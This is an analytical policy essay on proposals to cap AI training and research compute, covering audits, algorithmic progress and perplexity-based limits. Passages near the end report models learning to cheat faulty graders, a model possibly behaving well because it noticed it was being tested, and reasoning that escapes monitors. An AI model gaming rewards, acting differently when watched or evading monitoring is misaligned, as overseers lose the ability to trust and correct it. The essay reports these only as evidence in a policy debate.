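In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published in June 2026 along with a call for binding rules, Amodei explained why Anthropic had asked only for transparency until then. He cited the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, and the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can't foresee the effects of a new technology until it has become hard to control. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know exactly how, or which tests and safeguards would work. A law written then could have created a lot of paperwork and missed the worst risks.

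Amodei supported this with Anthropic's experience of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of commitments on which tests and safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. He wrote that when a company sets itself a fixed list of requirements, those that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. He added that Anthropic had seen this happen several times, and that a company can change its own policy much more easily than a legislature can change a law.

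This is useful testimony from a company that has tried to follow such rules, but it is hard to check. Amodei didn't name the wasteful requirements or explain how he got to 95%, so the figure is best read as an illustration. Anthropic was more positive in its July 2024 letter, where it called the policy effective and a reasonable burden after applying it to two major product launches, though it admitted that the first launch had revealed many ambiguities. Perhaps the policy worked less well as the models improved. Even so, the fault Amodei described in 2026 comes from fixed lists, and a law can avoid it by letting an agency revise them.

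Amodei also gave a political reason, writing that transparency laws and chip controls were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". This is in tension with his claim that transparency was the right approach at the time.

Gathering evidence before making policy is also risky if lawmakers need years to respond to it. The International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio and quoted in an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, warns that early measures may turn out to be useless but that waiting for stronger evidence could make it impossible to prevent the harm. Amodei made a similar point in 2023, when he advised the Senate to set policy for where the technology would be in two or three years. In 2026 he wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and worried that even the new measures were at least a year behind.

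The chip controls are a good test of the argument, because the government also wrote them early and under uncertainty, and it made the kind of mistake Amodei feared. The 2022 and 2023 rules both missed something important, and each time Nvidia designed chips to fit the limits. Anthropic asked officials to extend the controls to the H20 rather than concluding that they knew too little to regulate chips.

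There are fair reasons to treat chip exports and AI models differently. Officials can measure a chip's speed and memory without knowing what a future model will be able to do, whereas a rule about safe models has to define "safe". Mistaken chip exports are also harder to undo, because the US government can't recall chips once they are in China. And BIS can correct a bad export rule quickly.

But the California bill would also have created an agency that could revise its rules, and in 2024 Anthropic asked the legislature to remove that agency from the bill. Anthropic now also supports bills that would write chip limits into federal law, where they would be harder to correct. For chips, it evidently thinks a lasting rule is worth the risk of getting some details wrong.

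The argument about information is strongest against detailed safety requirements, and in 2024 it was a good reason not to let a new state agency write them. It is much weaker against a limit on compute, because officials who can count the chips in a shipment to Malaysia can also count the chips in a Texas data centre, and neither task requires knowing which safety tests work.

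## How a limit on domestic computing power would work

Counting the chips in a data centre is the easy part of limiting domestic computing power. Officials may also need to know whether the chips worked together on one model, or whether their owner used them for research or to answer customers' questions. The main proposals differ in how much of this information officials would need.

### A ceiling on the size of a training run

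In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the best-known early proposal for limiting AI training. Its open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to step in if they refused. The companies carried on. The letter had not defined "more powerful" in FLOP or any other unit that a government could use to enforce a limit.

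Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, later proposed specific limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants governments to cap the compute used to train any AI model at 10^27 FLOP, and the speed at which the model runs at 10^20 FLOP per second. The training limit is twice Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, so it would not have stopped any model that existed when he wrote. The speed limit is about the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Aguirre expects the two caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. For systems nearer human level, he relies on licences and strict liability.

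His way of counting closes some obvious loopholes. If a company distils a large model into a small one, the large model's training compute counts towards the small model's total, as does any later fine-tuning. But if the company trains several models and keeps only one, the compute used to train the others doesn't count, so the company could use far more than 10^27 FLOP to find out what works.

Aguirre's plan would begin in the United States. The government would ask every company that operates there or uses American-made chips to stop any run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, companies would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and chipmakers would have to build controls into their products. An agreement with China and other countries would follow.

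The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, wants a ceiling a thousand times lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Existing models could stay in use, but could receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

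Scher and colleagues chose such a low number because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods keep raising what a given amount of compute can do. For the same reason, the treaty would also ban research into more capable general AI. The treaty would be international, but each government would have to enforce it on its own companies, so it would work as a domestic cap for Anthropic.

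### Chips and FLOP in the same unit

A chip quota counts machines and a training ceiling counts work, but time connects the two. An H100 has the same peak speed as an H200, about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% use:

days needed = size of the run in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400)

Under the diffusion rule, a middle-tier country such as India could have bought 50,000 H100s on ordinary licences. Those chips would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. A buyer could have got 1,700 chips in a year without a licence, but they would take more than four years to complete the same run.

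| H100 chips | Where the number comes from | 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ceiling) | 10^26 FLOP (threshold in the state laws) | 10^27 FLOP (Aguirre's ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Largest cluster MIRI would leave unregistered | 5 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,700 | Diffusion rule, one buyer without a licence | 17 days | 4.7 years | 47 years |
| 50,000 | Diffusion rule, a country's ordinary licences | 14 hours | 58 days | 19 months |
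| 320,000 | Diffusion rule, a validated company in 2027 | 2 hours | 9 days | 3 months |

A quota limits how fast a country can train models but does not ban any model outright. India could have completed six runs of 10^26 FLOP a year. Under a training ceiling, extra chips only let a developer reach the limit sooner.

The domestic proposals also differ widely in strictness. Aguirre's cap would have restricted American companies less than the diffusion rule restricted India, which would have needed 19 months to train a model that large. Developers in both countries would have reached MIRI's ceiling and had to stop within a day.

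To make that ceiling enforceable, MIRI would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The November 2026 export rule applies only when a data centre rents about 47 times that much computing power to Chinese companies.

### A ceiling on the share of compute used for research

A company that may not start a large training run can still use its chips to look for better methods. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls the resulting buildup of unused discoveries a "software overhang". When the government allows a large run, capabilities jump. In the meantime, China could steal the discoveries.

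Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI development. In November 2026, the month in which Anthropic called for legal speed limits, two of his colleagues proposed restricting the research itself. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of its compute that a company may use to make AI more capable. In their example, which is an illustration and not any company's real accounts, that share falls from 66% to 20%:

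| Use of the company's compute | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training that improve capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the results | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count towards the cap. Most of the compute the company gives up goes to its customers, so the company keeps earning money from its chips.

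A company with a million H100s would still have 200,000 for capability research under this cap, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. The amount allowed also grows as the company adds chips. A company that more than triples its chips can do as much capability research as it did before the cap, so the government would have to keep lowering the percentage or also limit the total.

In a companion post, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They use the term to mean very rapid progress once AI systems do most AI research. They think a year is probably too short to prevent a disaster, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable.

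In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to develop the means to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could start with American companies and seek an agreement with other countries later. The group had published a broader plan in August 2026.

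Under the plan, the government would first impose an emergency measure requiring companies to use all their working chips to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. It would then replace this measure with one of two longer-lasting rules. One would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. The other would let them use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

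The group would eventually like to replace fixed percentages with a limit on each company's risk, as estimated by independent assessors. Its example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month. It admits that this is an enormous risk to accept and that the assessors' estimates might be wrong.

A practical advantage of the nine-month delay is that it barely slows research when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is then nearly as good as a new one. When progress is very fast, the old model is much weaker and the rule slows research a lot. A percentage cap restricts research immediately, even while AI contributes little to it. The forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, by elifland and romeo (2026), slightly favours the cap but treats using both as ideal.

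The AI Futures Project is confident that strong limits should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether strong limits would help today. All of them support trying milder versions now, such as requiring companies to devote 5% to 20% of their compute to safety research.

### A moratorium on new data centres

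Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on building AI data centres, to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. This would be by far the easiest limit to enforce. A large data centre needs permits, a power connection and months of building work, so officials can tell whether someone is building one without inspecting any computers.

A moratorium would also be the least precise option. It stops a company's computing power from growing but lets the company use its existing chips as it likes, including by moving them from serving customers to research. The company could also replace old chips with faster ones. An Nvidia B200 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s by the diffusion rule's measure, so an upgrade could more than double a building's computing power if there were enough electricity.

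American companies could also build abroad, as Anthropic warned in 2025 when it asked for faster permits at home. The exemption for American companies in the November 2026 export rules would make that fairly easy. A moratorium meant to slow AI, rather than to keep local electricity bills down, would therefore also need limits on chip exports to friendly countries.

The Institute for Progress, which favours the chip controls on China, recommends that Congress make sure companies can build data centres in America. Anthropic took a similar position in 2025.

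### How officials would enforce a research cap

Dean and Larsen's proposal describes the reporting in the most detail. The developer would first keep an internal database of every job that runs on its chips, with the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it would also record the code and data. If an AI agent started the job, the entry would identify that agent. For customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep their conversations, it would record only how much text the model handled.

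The company would then convert all chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sort the jobs using AI classifiers and human reviewers. Any job that improves capabilities would count towards the cap, even if it also improves safety. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would count because it would make the model more useful, even though it might also make it safer.

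Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that it is better to count too much of an AI company's work as capability work than too little. They point out that the simplest rule would count everything the company does. They would exempt some safety research and product development, but suggest dropping those exemptions if officials find them too hard to judge.

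Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the shares, its method, its estimated error rate and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as harmless. It would choose these projects at random, with a greater chance for those that used more compute. A mislabelled project that used 10% of the supposedly harmless research compute would have about a 96% chance of appearing in any one report, while one that used 1% would have a 26% chance.

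An outside auditor would check the report. According to Lifland, the auditor must establish both that the chips it can see are doing what the company says and that the company has no other chips. The first task requires access to the logs, and the second requires a full inventory.

The AI Futures Project would give auditors roughly the access that employees have, and would protect whistleblowers. For the inventory, officials could use the methods that Scher and colleagues propose for their treaty, including checking sales records and electricity use and making surprise inspections. The inventory would be easier to start because so few companies make AI chips.

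A company would break the rule if its capability share exceeded the cap in a reporting period, or if it published false figures. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by voluntarily including the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish. Later, they want companies to report the figures in financial reports or under a dedicated law, where false statements would carry heavier penalties. The cap could therefore rely partly on transparency rules that Anthropic supported, although Anthropic had not asked for a cap.

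Companies would be tempted to cheat, because a few extra percentage points of compute for research could be very valuable. The simplest way is to label capability research as safety work. A company could also pay another firm to generate training data on chips the auditor never sees, or train its next model on the answers it produces for customers.

The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations. It would also require them to publish most of the code and results from their safety research. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would therefore pay for the computing and share the discoveries with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make those experiments less useful. For that reason, the group would start with a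 safety requirement of about 5% and raise it only if the arrangement worked.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand a company determined to cheat. They believe stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of the total, a company with a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000 of them, which is more than the diffusion rule's ordinary quota for India. Even then, the cap would cut research from 66% of the total to at most 26%.

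### Whether the chips could enforce the limit themselves

Aguirre would rely less on auditors and more on the hardware. Each chip would stop after a fixed amount of computing until a "governor", such as the manufacturer or a government agency, sent a signed message allowing it to continue. Chips could also be built to connect only with those on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Phones already use similar technology to block unapproved software or lock after a theft.

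He argues that current AI chips have the features needed for a first version. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic and would keep inspectors beside the machines until better chips exist. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools for checking what a data centre is doing aren't ready to use. If governments agreed to pause training today, he expects they would probably have to shut data centres down.

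The pessimists' objection matters less for a purely American rule. A treaty has to catch governments that can tamper with chips and hide whole buildings, while an American regulator would deal with a few companies whose staff it can question and whose executives it can prosecute. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies would be enough for a domestic rule.

A training run spread over many small sites would be harder to detect. Under MIRI's draft treaty, chips form a cluster if they share a site, have fast connections between them or work together on a job. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that, because of this definition, the draft did not deal well enough with one such threat. A research cap on the few largest companies would be less vulnerable to this kind of evasion, since those companies could not move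 much of their work to clusters of 16 chips without falling far behind.

### Why advocates want to limit American developers

Chip controls on China restrict companies that are already behind. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If the main danger is an AI system that nobody can control, an American company is the most likely to build it, and a rule aimed only at China leaves that company free to develop AI as fast as it can.

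Scher and colleagues make the strongest version of the argument. They expect a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, to threaten everyone, whichever country builds it. They also quote Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Few people would accept such odds from any other industry, though the figure isn't limited to loss of control.

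American progress also helps Chinese developers, who distill American models and use published methods. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies could not yet stop a determined government from stealing their models. Slower progress at home would leave Chinese companies less to copy. Anthropic cites the same distillation and theft as reasons for stricter controls on China.

The case for a domestic cap is much weaker for someone who mainly fears that a dictatorship will use AI for conquest or repression, because the cap would restrain American companies and not the dictatorship. Amodei worries about both dangers, which helps explain how he could favour chip controls for years and support limits at home only much later.

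Advocates of a limit disagree about whether the United States should act alone. Scher and colleagues, and josefely (2026) in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, want any limit to bind China from the start. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's ninefold advantage in compute gives it room to slow down.

### What a cap would cost

The most direct drawback of a limit is losing the good that better models would have done. Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would come later, but he replies that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and that specialised systems need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of GPT-4. This is a good answer for tasks that a specialised model can do, but it is less convincing for research that depends on reasoning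 across many fields, where general models have improved with scale.

Investors would lose too. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company could serve well over twice as many customers, but its models would improve more slowly and it might have to cut prices to fill the extra capacity. Companies that borrowed to build data centres because they expected rapid progress might struggle to repay their loans. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would hurt the industry and financial markets but argue that the alternative is worse, which will persuade only people who share their view of the risk.

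A cap also gives the government new powers. MIRI's version would go furthest, since officials would track AI researchers and forbid some of their work. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, a handful of people might control a superintelligence, which would be worse for freedom. Aguirre's plan is less intrusive. It would collect figures on computation without giving officials access to a company's data or models, and it would affect few people outside the largest companies. The AI Futures Project points out that a uniform limit on compute is harder to turn against a company the government dislikes than a rule based on officials' judgement of risk.

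The timing might also be wrong. The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a fixed percentage would provide most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, although time would be more useful later, when the risks are higher and AI can help with safety research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* instead proposes adjustable limits on research compute and a tax on deploying models above a certain level of capability.

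Leicht nevertheless expects governments to try some form of pacing before long. In an Associated Press-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, though people who want slower progress may not support a particular cap. Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that politicians will rush to adopt a flawed version if nobody works out the details first.

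## What a limit on computing power catches and misses

The size of a training run is becoming a poor guide to what the model can do, which weakens a limit written in FLOP however well it is enforced. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The pseudonymous backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that this total includes both pretraining (the initial training on text) and reinforcement learning.

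Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one run, even if nothing limited its research. But he also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a long account of his article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

Leading models can now fall below the threshold in the three state laws, but it's uncertain how many do. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the word "most" doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more computing power. He guesses about 3 × 10^26 operations for Fable 5, but Anthropic hasn't published a figure.

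### How fast better methods erode a fixed limit

The best-known recent estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. Using three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, they measured how much capability rises with compute alone. They credited the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods, and concluded that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year:

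compute needed later = compute needed now ÷ 6^years

At a sixfold improvement in efficiency each year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The sixfold figure is very uncertain because estimates from the three Llama families differed, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues looked only at the models with the most efficient methods, their central estimate was ninefold.

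Developers who are catching up may improve faster still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and finds that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The last column of the table shows how long it would take for a result that needs 10^26 FLOP today to fit under the 10^24 ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

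| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (2024 estimate) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold (MIRI, low) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI, high) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.1 years |

Even the slowest of these rates would make a fixed limit obsolete within a few years. At six-fold a year, a model trained two years from now at Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would match one that takes 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP today. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has wanted since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP, but that would offset only about 15 months of progress at the same rate.

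Export rules have the same problem. A data centre may rent up to about 760 H200s to Chinese companies without a licence. In a hundred days, those chips can do only a fortieth of the computing in a 10^26 FLOP training run, but in roughly two years that could be enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP now.

These calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains why that may be wrong. A new method might halve the compute needed at 10^15 FLOP but cut it a thousandfold at 10^25, and research from 2025 suggests that a handful of such methods account for most of the progress in pretraining. If so, the developers with the most compute benefit most from new ideas, and a low limit on compute would lose its effect more slowly than a high one. That would help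 both the chip controls and MIRI's treaty. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test whether savings vary with scale.

### One training run and a whole stock of chips

Less than seven months before Kaplan's article, Anthropic's 2028 paper argued for chip controls on the grounds that access to advanced chips was the critical bottleneck in AI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. This seems at first to conflict with the idea that algorithms have dominated progress.

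Better methods and larger training runs contribute similar amounts to progress. According to McGuire, the compute used for frontier training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If methods improve sixfold a year, they account for about 56% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, and larger runs account for 44%. If methods improve fourfold, as Amodei estimated earlier, the shares are almost equal. Kaplan's "dominated" fits Anthropic's recent models better than it fits the long-run average.

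More importantly, the better algorithms came from experiments that used a lot of compute. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which set how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly. Small experiments aren't enough, because the ideas they produce may not work at scale. In one project the paper describes, Claude agents used about $18,000 worth of compute on an open problem in AI safety and did far better than two human researchers, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

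A single training run is now a small part of what such a company spends. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Epoch AI analysis *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on H200s. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that is about $175 million, so the quarter's spending would have paid for more than fifty such runs. Most of the money presumably went to serving customers, running experiments and producing training data.

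So Anthropic's two positions are compatible, but together they imply that chip controls can only limit how many experiments Chinese developers run and how many customers they serve, which is not what the company usually emphasises. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. If used for nothing else, these chips could complete nearly seventy training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days, so no realistic tightening of the controls would stop a Chinese company from completing one.

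How far America's lead in computing power keeps it ahead depends on whether Chinese developers can get American methods without repeating the experiments. If China gets no more chips and methods improve fourfold a year, a seven-to-one advantage in computing power means a lag of 17 months. The lag is 13 months if methods improve sixfold a year, and only six to eight months at MIRI's catch-up rates. That last range is close to the average gap of seven months Epoch AI measured up to the end of 2025, which suggests that Chinese developers have been catching up largely by learning from others.

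If that is right, protecting methods may help the American lead as much as withholding chips does. Yet in 2025 Anthropic asked for much milder rules on laboratory security than on chips.

Kaplan's figures are a good argument against a domestic limit on the size of a single run. A company could use its software overhang, Lifland's term for unused discoveries, in runs below the limit without waiting for a higher one. The figures are a much weaker argument against Dean and Larsen's proposal to limit the share of compute that a company uses for research, because if compute is the most important resource for research, their proposal would restrict what research depends on most.

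There is some evidence that even this would slow research less than its supporters hope. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to dramatically affect innovation. But his list leaves out methods that companies keep secret, and the compute needed for the more compute-intensive innovations doubled every year. A cap might therefore hold back innovation in 2027 even if it would have had little effect in 2024.

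Anthropic has begun to publish the kind of data that a research cap would require. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute, and includes Anthropic's own figures. The paper offers these figures to inform the public and governments, not as the basis for a cap.

Efficient training also makes secret projects easier. backslashN considers a proposal called Plan A, under which developers could safely publish their algorithms because officials would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If a few thousand chips are enough to use them, officials would have to find many more clusters. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He guessed that the methods introduced in 2026 reduce the compute needed by about a factor of three, so that a model like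 Fable 5 would still need about 10^26 FLOP.

### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI has proposed measuring the model instead of the compute. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested on 22 November that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the calculation uses the one it gave to the token that actually came next:

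loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower is better for both. Researchers usually report the loss, also called log-perplexity, and measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. The loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November 2026. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 40% to 48%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%. He says he doesn't know what those capabilities will be.

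He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The full passage appears in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

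There may be little time to set the first limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the testing organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. At the faster rate, it would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

Kaplan answered by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures, which also fell much faster in 2026. He regards loss as an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own, mainly because it takes no account of reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which 机器之心 reproduces:

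| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Developers could also make the loss higher than it needs to be. They normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. Kaplan argues that a company could change that schedule, or train the model partly on a different objective, and still get an equally good product after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. Hiding a finished model's abilities would hurt the company more, because it would have to either sell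 a worse product or lie about it.

His last objection is about safety. If a limit covered only pretraining, laboratories would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat when the grading has mistakes. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that laboratories could also use the time to find better training methods.

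Kaplan supported the safety argument with automated tests for misaligned behaviour in four Claude models. The scores, where lower is better, improved with the size of the pretrained model, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the large Fable 5.2. Four models are weak evidence, and Fable 5.2 also seemed the most aware of being tested, which may be why it behaved well. Kaplan acknowledged this, as well as OpenAI's opposite worry that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. He thinks the models that do the monitoring will improve too.

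### Whether perplexity is still better than counting compute

Most of Kaplan's criticism applies to a limit based only on pretraining loss, but Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements". Kaplan would add the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. They disagree more about which measurement should come first than about what to measure.

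Supporters of perplexity can reasonably reply that it fixes the main fault of a compute limit. A more efficient training method lowers the loss without adding to the FLOP count, so a limit on loss would not weaken as pretraining became more efficient. For this reason, a commentator called Tenobrus calls perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan himself considers loss a far better indicator of ability than total training compute.

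A compute limit has the advantage that a FLOP count can include both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Under Aguirre's ceiling, for example, a company could not get around it by shifting compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

Comparing laboratories by perplexity is also awkward. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into twice as many tokens. That model's loss per token will be half as large, though it predicts no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would be unfair to Anthropic. Measuring loss per character would largely solve this, and OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments are easy. But the laboratories would still have to agree on a test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

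In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects to both kinds of limit on models. He shares Lifland's worry about a software overhang and prefers caps on research compute. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity would be harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

None of this gives the US government a substitute for chip controls on China. The government can deny a chip export license without the buyer's cooperation, but measuring a model's perplexity requires running the model. A Chinese company would have to submit to testing or publish its weights, and once it had published them, the limit would come too late.

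## Testing, blocking powers and speed limits

Anthropic's proposals for binding rules use compute to decide which companies the rules cover, not to limit what those companies may train. It published the first in June 2026, alongside an essay in which Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough. He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to find software flaws had convinced him that AI now threatened banks, infrastructure and national security. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He wanted regulation like that carried out by agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

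### The June testing proposal

*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes rules for companies that develop models with more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the three state laws. By Epoch AI's estimates, the lower threshold would add OpenAI's GPT-5 but still exclude the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

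The financial threshold exempts some developers regardless of what their models can do. In July Amodei called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, but under the June framework a start-up with a dangerous model, $300 million in revenue and a modest research budget would have no obligations. Anthropic suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities later, because dangerous models may eventually need less compute.

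Covered companies would have to test their models for four risks: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results with each materially more capable model and assess their overall risk every six months. They would also have to protect their models' weights and hire people to try to break in. Penalties would grow with a company's global revenue, unlike the fixed maximum of $3 million in Illinois and New York. Anthropic returned to a 15-day deadline for incident reports, although it had backed the Illinois bill, which set a 72-hour deadline.

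Within six months of the law's enactment, each company would also need an independent evaluator with no financial interest in it. The evaluator would read the unredacted reports, examine the most capable models, question the company and publish a review saying whether it agreed with the company's view of the risk. To prevent companies from seeking out lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that the government rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random when the stakes are high. A government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself.

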